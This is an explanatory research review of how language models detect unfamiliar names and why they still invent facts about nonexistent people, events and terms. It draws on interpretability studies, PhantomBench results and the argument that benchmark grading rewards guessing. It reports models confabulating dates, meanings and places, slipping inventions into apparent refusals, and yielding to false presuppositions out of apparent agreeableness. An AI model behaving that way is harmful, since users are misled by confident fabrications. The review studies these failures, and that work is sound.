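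Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues also supports this. They gave a model the training data in context, had it generate rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data improved results on every dataset and in many cases worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. So weights can hold reversed facts if the training text states them. Even without the added text, fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals in the large hierarchy. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models can also learn reversals from related facts. Training on both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" could lead a model to associate eagles with birds.

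The advantage of context has limits, some of which apply directly to novel entities. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy in context dropped considerably, perhaps because models make poorer use of a long text full of unfamiliar words. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the facts in context than after fine-tuning. Context also helped very little with the kinds most like the dovrel, for which the documents gave only one fact, the broader category each belonged to. But those tests were harder than the dovrel passage because Lampinen and colleagues had replaced even words like "bird" with nonsense, so the model could not use what it already knew about birds.

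In-context learning has no advantage over fine-tuning on some tasks. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on artificial languages, which are sets of strings that follow fixed rules. Fine-tuning was better on new strings of the kind the model had already processed, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. In-context learning also depended more on which tokens the language used, even when the rules were identical.

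Facts that a model learns in training can still spread to related entities. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, continued the pre-training of models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, adding text about eight invented entities. The text never stated how the entities were grouped, but those in the same group had more properties in common. The researchers taught one entity an extra property P and withheld it from its closest relative. They also taught each of the more distant entities a property of its own. They then measured how much more readily the model gave P to the close relative than it gave that relative the other properties:

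> induction advantage = log p(P | relative) − average of log p(distant entity's property | relative)

The advantage was positive, so the new property spread mainly within the group. The advantage disappeared when the entities had no shared properties to group them by. If dovrels and marrets are alike in many ways and dovrels have blue feet, it is reasonable to guess that marrets do too. A model that stated this guess as fact would be overgeneralizing, but the experiment compared probabilities and doesn't show how often a model would do that.

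Given the same amount of data, the larger models showed a smaller advantage. They also memorised individual facts faster, which Sobotka and colleagues suspect reduced their need to rely on the groups. The experiments used small models and a tiny set of facts, so the result may not hold for the largest models. Still, a developer could find that a big model recalls a newly trained fact perfectly but infers little from it.

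Sobotka and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompt groups entities differently from the training data. They used two models with about a billion parameters each. As the prompt repeated its evidence for the new grouping, both models began to generalize new properties according to that grouping instead of the one they had learned in training. If training had grouped dovrels with seabirds and a user's document grouped them with pigeons, such a model would come to predict that dovrels behave like pigeons, even if the document was wrong.

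## How a model registers that a name is unfamiliar

If a user asks when an unfamiliar person, such as Oskar Pell, was born, a model should abstain. It can do that and still answer questions about famous people only if its activations differ between unfamiliar and familiar names. Activity that marks this difference is a familiarity signal. Researchers have found such signals in many models, but showing that a model uses them when it abstains is much harder.

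### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues introduced the idea that models have specific internal features for familiarity, which they found using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activation as the sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, has a number for how active it is, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as expressions of doubt.

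Ferrando and colleagues wanted features that respond to familiarity itself, whatever kind of thing the name belongs to. They searched in three steps:

1. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts about players, films, cities and songs, and recorded which features were active at the last token of each name.
2. They scored each feature by the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known names. For features that mark known names, they subtracted the other way round.
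3. They discarded features that were often active on random text, then chose the one whose lowest score across the four kinds of entity was highest.

The feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the feature for known names responded to the real versions. Such features separated known from unknown names best in the middle layers.

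The researchers then tested the features by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-name direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time. Adding the known-name direction made it abstain slightly less often than usual. In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented facts about him when the known-name direction was added. When the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-name direction, abstention fell sharply.

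The sparse autoencoders learned their features from the base model, which had not been trained to abstain. The same features still affected the chat model, so post-training probably connected abstention to a distinction the base model already made.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads in the later layers copy attributes from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Steering towards "unknown" reduced this attention even for famous names. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

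### An apology by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku by dividing its activations into features and estimating which features increase or reduce the activity of others. Among other questions, they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known sportsman, and the model's answer was an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him. As a base model, without the chat format, it had continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

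They explain the apology with a circuit that works like this:

1. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which make an apology more likely.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the model has facts about the name, "known answer" and "known entity" features become active and suppress the other two groups.

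The model therefore declines to answer by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features linked to him suppress the apology and the model answers "Basketball". Nothing suppresses the apology for Batkin, but when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in that question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

The circuit can misfire when the model has facts about a name but not the one the question asks for. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, it said it could not confidently name a paper. Several of the "known answer" features that respond to Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though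 more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

The same error could affect a new person with a familiar name. If a user asks about a Dick Hanley born last year, the name may activate "known answer" features associated with the swimmer, and the circuit would then suppress the apology even though the model has no information about the younger Hanley. Nobody has tested this case directly, but it follows from how the circuit treats Karpathy.

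Two of the Anthropic results fit the account less well. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features alone did not make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan. The interventions that did work had to push features far above the levels they reached on the original questions. Features might behave differently at those levels, a problem later researchers took up.

### Familiarity comes in degrees

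Some names are only slightly familiar, so a useful signal should have intermediate values. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested for such values with 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities and 240 invented names. The real entities were spread evenly over ten bands of popularity on Polish Wikipedia. For each of twelve models, he trained a classifier to tell the most popular entities from the invented ones, using activations at the end of a short question, before the model answered. He then checked whether the classifier's scores also rose with popularity among the real entities.

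The scores tracked popularity mainly in models with extra training on Polish. The rank correlation between score and popularity averaged between 0.28 and 0.57 for the Polish families Bielik and PLLuM, but was at most 0.11 for Gemma-4 and Qwen3, although both could tell real names from invented ones. PLLuM provides the best evidence on the cause, because its developers made it by continuing to train existing models on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.10 in one original model to 0.28 in its PLLuM version, and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another pair. Model size alone made little difference in Qwen3, whose correlation stayed near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

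The signal also persisted when the question changed language. In an earlier set of well-known, obscure and invented Polish entities, Brzezinka kept each name and replaced the Polish question around it with an English one. Classifiers trained on questions in one language kept 96 to 101% of their performance in the other when separating well-known from invented names. On names they had not trained on, they kept 98 to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74 to 93% in Gemma-4. Since the names stayed the same, these results show that the signal depends little on the wording of the question. The experiment did not test whether the signal would be the same for the Polish and English forms of a person's name.

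A classifier might do well because invented names look odd. Brzezinka's best test of this used only the letters of each name and reached an AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen item of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen item of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers using the activations of the largest model in each family reached 0.86 to 0.93. Spelling could therefore account for much of the separation, but not all of it.

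Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, checked samples of their real and invented names against the public training text of the Pythia models. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name between zero and two times. In Pythia models with more than 2 billion parameters, a simple classifier separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90. The models still tended to complete sentences about unknown people with a specific place of birth rather than a safer, vaguer phrase such as "his hometown".

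Other models also fail to act on the distinction. In 1,600 answers each, the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never abstained. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts* found abstention only in Gemma-4-12B, which abstained in 52 to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of its answers about cities. Its abstentions therefore depended on the kind of entity as well as on familiarity. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models answered "unknown" for little-known names, while others always wrote a confident biography.

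### Detecting a fake name and acting on it

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction that reveals whether a name is fake can also be pushed to make a model abstain. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, in 50 questions and about real things in another 50. From the fifth layer onwards, a simple classifier separated the two sets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000.

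They built a detection direction from the same activations by subtracting the average for real entities from the average for fake ones. It also separated the two groups perfectly, but steering the model along it made the model abstain less often and invent more. A sparse-autoencoder feature responded to unfamiliar names, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model abstained.

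Pushing the model along another detection direction substantially reduced invention, from about 70% to about 40%. Galeone and colleagues built this direction from the model's output vocabulary by contrasting words that open cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately", with words that open confident ones, such as "The". The direction was therefore designed around the first words of an answer rather than the model's response to fake names.

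They then measured the angle between each detection direction and a direction that promotes refusal words. Identical directions are 0° apart, and unrelated ones are close to 90° apart. The vocabulary-based detection direction was about 83° from the refusal direction, and the one from activations was slightly more than 90° from it. The signal for a fake name was large, but it hardly affected the words that would begin a refusal. In the late layers, the model's activation mostly favoured repeating the start of the name, "Nor".

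However, the angle does not predict what a model will do. Llama 3.2 1B had nearly the same angle, 78°, and abstained on every invented entity. It still answered questions about real entities, so some information about which ones were fake must have reached its decision by another route.

As a partial remedy, Galeone and colleagues rotated the vocabulary-based detection direction 15° towards refusal and steered Gemma with the result. On invented facts with plausible names, such as a "Treaty of Valmora", the model's abstention rate rose from 13% to 60%, and it wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. This test did not include the unrotated direction, so it is unclear whether the rotation helped. In a preliminary trial with 20 fake entities, the model abstained on 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

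The perfect detection also came from an easy test, because names like Norlandia sound invented. The size of the name's input embedding alone, before any layer had processed it, identified fakes with 83% accuracy. However, one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, so spelling is not the whole explanation.

### Does the model use the feature?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested Ferrando and colleagues' features. Steering with the unknown-name feature again increased abstentions, from 132 to 316 on 400 questions about unknown entities. But the steering raised the feature to about 118, while its highest value without steering in their tests was about 32.

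So they set the feature to a high but natural value, about 15.5, at the last token of the name. On 400 new questions, abstentions rose only from 148 to 154, which could be chance. Setting the feature to 118 at the same token raised them to 196. The original steering had a larger effect partly because it also changed the tokens after the name.

Next, they paired each question about an unknown entity with one about a known entity of the same kind and exchanged the feature's values between them. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstained on 27.7 percentage points more of the unknown questions than of the known ones. Che and Li asked how much of that gap the exchange could transfer:

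> share installed = rise in abstention when a known name gets the unknown name's value ÷ natural gap in abstention
>
> share removed = fall in abstention when an unknown name gets the known name's value ÷ natural gap in abstention

A feature would score 1 on the first measure if it accounted for the whole difference, and 1 on the second if the model depended on it completely. In two models, Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between activations for known and unknown names.

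| What they exchanged | Model | Share installed | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The unknown-name feature therefore transferred only about three of the 27.7 points, and none of the four single-feature results differs significantly from zero. Che and Li conclude that even if a feature tracks familiarity and can steer abstention, this does not show that the model uses it. Their methods could detect an effect at natural values, since refusals rose by 29 points when they set a different direction, for refusing instructions, to a value typical of refusals.

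The results for the broader direction are hard to explain with a single simple mechanism. In Llama, copying in its value from an unknown name nearly reproduced the normal rate of abstention, but removing it made little difference. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Llama may have backup components that carry the same information, so the small effect of removal is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

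In another experiment, Gemma answered more questions correctly when they used a video game's usual title, "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used its abbreviation, "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none. This suggests that the activation at the common name contains the information the model lacks when it reads the rare one, but that the known-name feature does not.

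The same doubt applies to the strongest steering result on a newer model. Brzezinka found that steering Gemma-4-12B towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards "familiar" cut abstention about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Steering in random directions by the same amount only garbled the text. But Brzezinka steered at every position in both the question and the answer, and he notes that the result does not show that the model's ordinary response to a name affects its decision whether to answer by the same route.

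### From a signal to self-knowledge

It is tempting to conclude from a familiarity signal that a model knows that it does not know. In the functional sense of "know" that concerns behaviour and not experience, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some activity in the model separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones.
2. This activity reflects what the model can recall, and not only how the name looks or how famous its bearer is.
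3. The model uses this activity when it answers or abstains.
4. When someone asks the model whether it can answer, its reply also depends on this activity and stays accurate as its knowledge changes.

The evidence that models' internal activity separates familiar from unfamiliar names is strong, since different methods find this in many models. The evidence that the activity reflects recall is mixed. Brzezinka's classifier supports this interpretation, because it still helped to predict wrong answers in two models after he controlled for the entity's popularity. The Karpathy case counts against it, because the signal reflected knowledge of the person, while the question was about his papers. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature at the end of the question that differed between right and wrong answers, but its AUROC was only 0.73. It also responded to phrases such as "remains under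 investigation", so it seems to represent uncertainty more generally.

Che and Li's results, and those of Galeone and colleagues, mainly weaken the premise that models use the familiarity signal to decide whether to answer. They cast doubt on whether information about familiarity affects that decision through the particular features and directions that researchers had found. They do not show that abstention is unrelated to familiarity, because if a model abstains more often on unknown names than on known ones, some information about familiarity must be affecting its decision. The premise fails more simply for models that never abstain, because the signal has no visible effect on whether they answer.

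A signal can also affect the decision and still lose. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models on questions with no definite answer and on passages that lacked the information needed. Just before the first word of the answer, they computed a margin:

> margin = score of the likeliest token that begins an answer − score of the likeliest token that begins an abstention

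A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, but still positive for 27% of them on average. The parts of the model that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small classifier that took these parts as separate inputs was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin, so summing them into the margin loses some of the available information.

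This pattern is almost the reverse of the Anthropic account, in which the model apologizes by default and knowledge suppresses the apology. The two findings may not conflict, because Nguyen and colleagues studied many kinds of missing information in smaller open models, while the Anthropic researchers traced a few questions about names in one model.

The premise about what a model says about its own knowledge has the least support. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and it favoured "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the familiarity features shifted the answer only slightly. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such judgements more directly by asking models whether they could answer a question correctly and measuring the probability of "yes". In the Qwen2.5 models,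 restoring disturbed activations affected this judgement most at about two-thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier work had placed the recall of facts at about one-third. The difference suggests that the judgement is a separate step that can go wrong even when recall works.

A model's judgement of whether it can answer a question can become less reliable when the model learns new facts. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on factual questions. All seven then answered more of them correctly, but in six the judgement became worse at predicting which answers would be right. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39 to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgement fell from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Further training on the judgement itself reversed the decline. Without that step, a model fine-tuned on facts about Oskar Pell could give his birth date correctly but, when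 asked, say that it cannot answer questions about him.

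## Why models invent facts about things that do not exist

A model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer a question about it. Jung and Gonen asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, where the nonexistent "Delta Air train crash" happened, and it answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave the disaster a second name. Their benchmark, PhantomBench, is useful for testing explanations of such answers because the rate of invention varies greatly across models and questions.

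### What PhantomBench asks

PhantomBench contains 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are terms, such as "pericline circuit", and 25,510 are entities, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike". (The paper's text gives 25,890 entities, but its table gives 25,510, which matches the total.) About three-quarters of the terms come from one medical dataset, and the rest are medical, scientific or legal. Most of the entities are events, including elections, conferences and accidents. Jung and Gonen left out people's names for privacy reasons, so the benchmark includes no people like Oskar Pell.

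To invent a term, Jung and Gonen's program replaced half the words of a real one, sometimes with blends of two real words. To invent an entity, it sorted phrases by how often they occurred in real names, then completed common ones such as "Battle for" with rarer ones such as "Wagner". Some results, such as "Hama Battle of Fort", are clumsy and may be easier to reject than a carefully made fake. The program searched for each name, in four styles of capitalisation, in 2.3 trillion tokens of text from websites, academic papers, books and other sources.

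Jung and Gonen asked four questions about each concept: whether it exists, what it means, when it happened or first appeared, and where. For some terms they also asked about the origin of the name, its uses and related ideas. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply abstained or hallucinated. On a sample of 120 replies, the judge agreed with four human raters at least as often as they agreed with one another. Six small open models answered questions about the whole benchmark, and 15 other models answered questions about subsets of it. These are the percentages of hallucinated replies for the six:

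| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

Across the four questions, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated in 73.3% of its replies and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. Gemma 3's rate was more than four times that of Gemma 2, an earlier model of similar size from the same company, so newer models don't necessarily hallucinate less. Llama's rate is low partly because it tends to abstain in general. It also abstained relatively often when asked about common things that do exist.

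Larger models were not reliably better either. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly declined as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model gave locations for 43.1% of the invented entities, compared with 16.1% for the 14-billion model. For Llama 3, the figure rose from 3.7% at 8 billion parameters to 36.2% at 70 billion. Perhaps a larger model has more material for building a plausible answer, or perhaps the smaller Llama declines more questions of every kind. Jung and Gonen did not test the 70-billion model on common concepts, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B hallucinated about half as often as the original (47% against 90%), but a legal version of Mistral 7B hallucinated more often than its original (90% against 64%).

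Models that reason in writing before they answer were good at denying that invented things exist, but they did poorly on almost all the other questions. DeepSeek-R1 32B, for example, supplied meanings for 67% of the invented terms. The models that don't reason were different models, so other differences in training could explain these results. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B, which invented locations for entities 80.4% of the time at low effort and 67.5% at medium effort. But nearly half of its medium-effort replies to that question ran out of space before reaching an answer, and Jung and Gonen counted only the finished ones.

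### Questions that take existence for granted

The question "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike take place?" presupposes that the strike happened. A simple explanation for confabulation may be that the model takes the existence of the thing from the question and fills in the missing detail. Most questions of this form in training text presumably concern real events, so a date is a likely continuation.

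The existence questions support this explanation. All six models in the table hallucinated less when asked whether a thing exists than when asked what it means. The contrast is greatest for GPT-OSS 20B at low effort, which accepted only 4.7% of invented entities as real but gave locations for 80.4%. Llama 3 70B accepted 8% and gave locations for 36%. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* also found that a similar model, Llama 3.3 70B, could usually tell what is real. Of 156 real, fictional and made-up things, it misjudged whether only five were real, and four of those were made up. So models often supply details about things whose existence they would deny if asked.

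However, presupposition can't be the whole explanation. Asking when a strike took place presupposes the strike at least as firmly as asking what a term means presupposes the term, yet models invented dates less often than meanings. Llama 3.1 8B gave dates for only 1.4% of the concepts, although it accepted 10.0% as real when asked directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29.3% of the invented entities as real and explained 28.6% of them, so the presupposition in the second question made no visible difference for that model.

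Jung and Gonen suggest that the range of plausible answers matters too. A date has to be specific, whereas many definitions of an unknown term could sound right. The words in a name can also suggest a meaning. "Levamisole dermatitis" sounds like a skin reaction to the drug levamisole, and a model could sensibly offer that as a guess, but nothing in the name indicates a year. The scoring may also make the date questions look safer than they are. If a model replies that the strike has no single date, the judge can count this as an abstention, even though the model has accepted that the strike happened.

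*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it keeps each claim the same and changes only how firmly the user assumes it. It used about 13,000 claims on real subjects, such as the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile. A neutral question asked whether the claim was true. A stronger version described the claim as widely accepted and asked for further evidence. The study tested six models in 13 setups, with reasoning on and off or at different levels. In every setup, the stronger version reduced how often the model contradicted false claims, by 5 to 25 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning contradicted 84.0% of the false claims in neutral questions and 76.4% in the stronger ones.

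The stronger wording also made all 13 setups more likely to agree with true claims, so it increased agreement in general. When users demanded a report confirming a false claim, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted it only 58.8% of the time. That drop is harder to interpret, because the user had changed the task from answering a question to writing a report. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models treat agreement as what the user wants. Sieker and Lachenmaier (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, found that models' success at rejecting false political presuppositions also varied with the linguistic construction.

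The false claims in these experiments concern things a model may have read about, so the effect may be larger or smaller for invented entities. But the experiments vary the user's assumption while holding the claim constant, which PhantomBench does not do, so they are better evidence that presupposition helps cause the errors rather than just being common in harder questions.

### Rare diseases and false asides

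Invented terms matter partly because they can stand in for rare real ones. A model's abstention rate on invented concepts accounts for 57% of the variation in its rate on rare ones (the square of their 0.755 correlation). For common concepts, the figure is 10%. The rates for invented and rare concepts rise and fall together but need not be equal. A developer who trains a model to decline questions about invented diseases should therefore expect it to decline more questions about very rare ones too, including some it could have answered.

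The hallucination rates in the table leave out inventions inside abstentions. Jung and Gonen found inventions in about one in six of the abstentions they checked by hand. When asked about the Delta Air crash, for example, Qwen 3 8B wrote that no such event seemed to be documented, but then invented a 2017 derailment near Atlanta's airport that had briefly grounded a Delta plane. If Llama 3.1 8B's abstentions contained inventions at the same rate as that small sample, about 23% of its replies would contain an invention, rather than 7.3%.

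### Facts that appear only once in training

Presupposition can explain why some questions lead a model to invent facts more often than others, but not why a model that lacks a fact makes one up at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain this statistically, starting with the base model, before any conversational training.

They start from the observation that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Any base model can serve as a crude judge of statements if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which makes a poor judge must also make errors when it writes:

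> error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

For a question about a birthday, the second term is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model assigns more than the chosen probability to its own output with how often it does so to the training text. Ordinary pre-training keeps δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

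Birthdays follow no pattern. A model that has never read Oskar Pell's birthday can't work it out from his name, so it can't tell the right date from the wrong ones. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one that has not appeared at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern somebody whose birthday the model never read. The model will often give a date anyway, because it imitates text in which people state birthdays. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

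> error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of facts that appear once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20%, E is 364 and N is 100 million, the second and third terms together subtract about two percentage points. A perfectly calibrated base model would then be wrong at least 18% of the time.

This lower bound does not make hallucination inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. But it would imitate human text very poorly, and pre-training rewards models for imitating human text well.

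The theorem also does not apply directly to PhantomBench. It is about errors on questions drawn from the same source as the training data, each with a correct answer that a model could have learned. Questions about the invented Dock Hill miners' strike come from outside that source, and no date is correct. But a model has little basis for telling an invented strike from a real one it never read about, so whatever habit it has learned for unfamiliar real events will probably carry over to invented ones.

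### When a wrong guess costs nothing

Post-training partly replaces that habit with abstention. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, declines by default when asked about unknown names. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage abstention. Under ordinary grading, a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading.

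They propose telling the model in the prompt that it should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and then subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.) If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is:

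> p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, 75% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| Reply "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. Under ordinary grading, the second model wins by 64 points to 60. With the 75% threshold, the first model still has 60 points, but the second loses 108 for its 36 mistakes and ends with −44.

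Ordinary grading rewards guessing only on questions about real things, since no guess about an invented thing can be right. A developer who selects or trains a model for its score on questions about real things therefore favours guessing, and the model may then guess about an invented strike as well.

### How much the grading argument explains

Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary grading gives developers an incentive to build models that guess, but they did not train the same model under two scoring rules to measure the effect. Developers face much the same leaderboards, yet Gemma 3 12B hallucinated ten times as often as Llama 3.1 8B. Grading may push all models towards guessing, but how much each one guesses must depend on other choices in its training.

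The threshold rule also depends on a model's confidence being accurate. Under the rule, a model that is 90% sure of a date it has invented should still answer. This is a serious problem because models' estimates of whether they can answer a question are often wrong, and post-training may make those estimates worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint results in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. The proposed penalty would at least lower an overconfident model's score, which would give developers a reason to reduce overconfidence.

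OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions, such as Oskar's date of birth, have no available answer. Learning more will therefore not be enough to eliminate hallucination. OpenAI argues that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain.

Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. Some errors do more harm than others, but their rule treats an invented birthday the same as an invented dose of medicine.

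### Where current models stand

The most advanced commercial models tested in PhantomBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, are well behind the leading models of late 2026, and there appear to be no comparable results on invented entities for those newer models. The closest large test is AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult factual questions about real things. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched it for much the same reason that Kalai and colleagues give, which is that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers rewards models for attempting every question. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, which is equivalent to setting a 50% confidence threshold for answering.

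A separate figure, the hallucination rate, measures guessing. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis published these rates:

| Model | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
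| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

The 59% is a share of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get right, not of all its answers. A model that gets 90 questions right, six wrong and abstains on four has a rate of 60%. One that gets 40 right, six wrong and abstains on 54 has a rate of 10%, although both made six mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had the best main score when the test began in November 2025, even though its hallucination rate was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, so this figure may not be strictly comparable with the 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Still, such a large drop within about a year suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing.

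We can't use these rates to predict how often the same models would invent facts about a strike that never happened. Each question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, and a model that gets it wrong may know a good deal about the subject and misremember one detail. A model has no facts to misremember about an invented entity.

Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, has a test called BullshitBench v2, whose 100 questions combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that make no sense. In results for models up to early 2026, models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, although the other two came from OpenAI and Google. More reasoning did not reliably raise the rejection rate, and it lowered the rate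 in several model families. Arena suggests that training models to solve every problem may lead them to work on an answer instead of checking whether the question makes sense.

The rise from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 supports Arena's view that developers can train a model to challenge bad questions. But a model may be able to detect a nonsensical combination of familiar terms from the wording alone, and the name "Dock Hill miners' strike" contains no such clue.

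### What a web search changes

If a search for the Dock Hill miners' strike finds nothing, the model has a good reason to abstain. Jung and Gonen noticed chatbots with web search doing this, but they don't report how often, and they warn that it won't work everywhere. A search in a language with fewer web pages may find nothing about things that do exist, and hospitals or security agencies may not allow a model to search.

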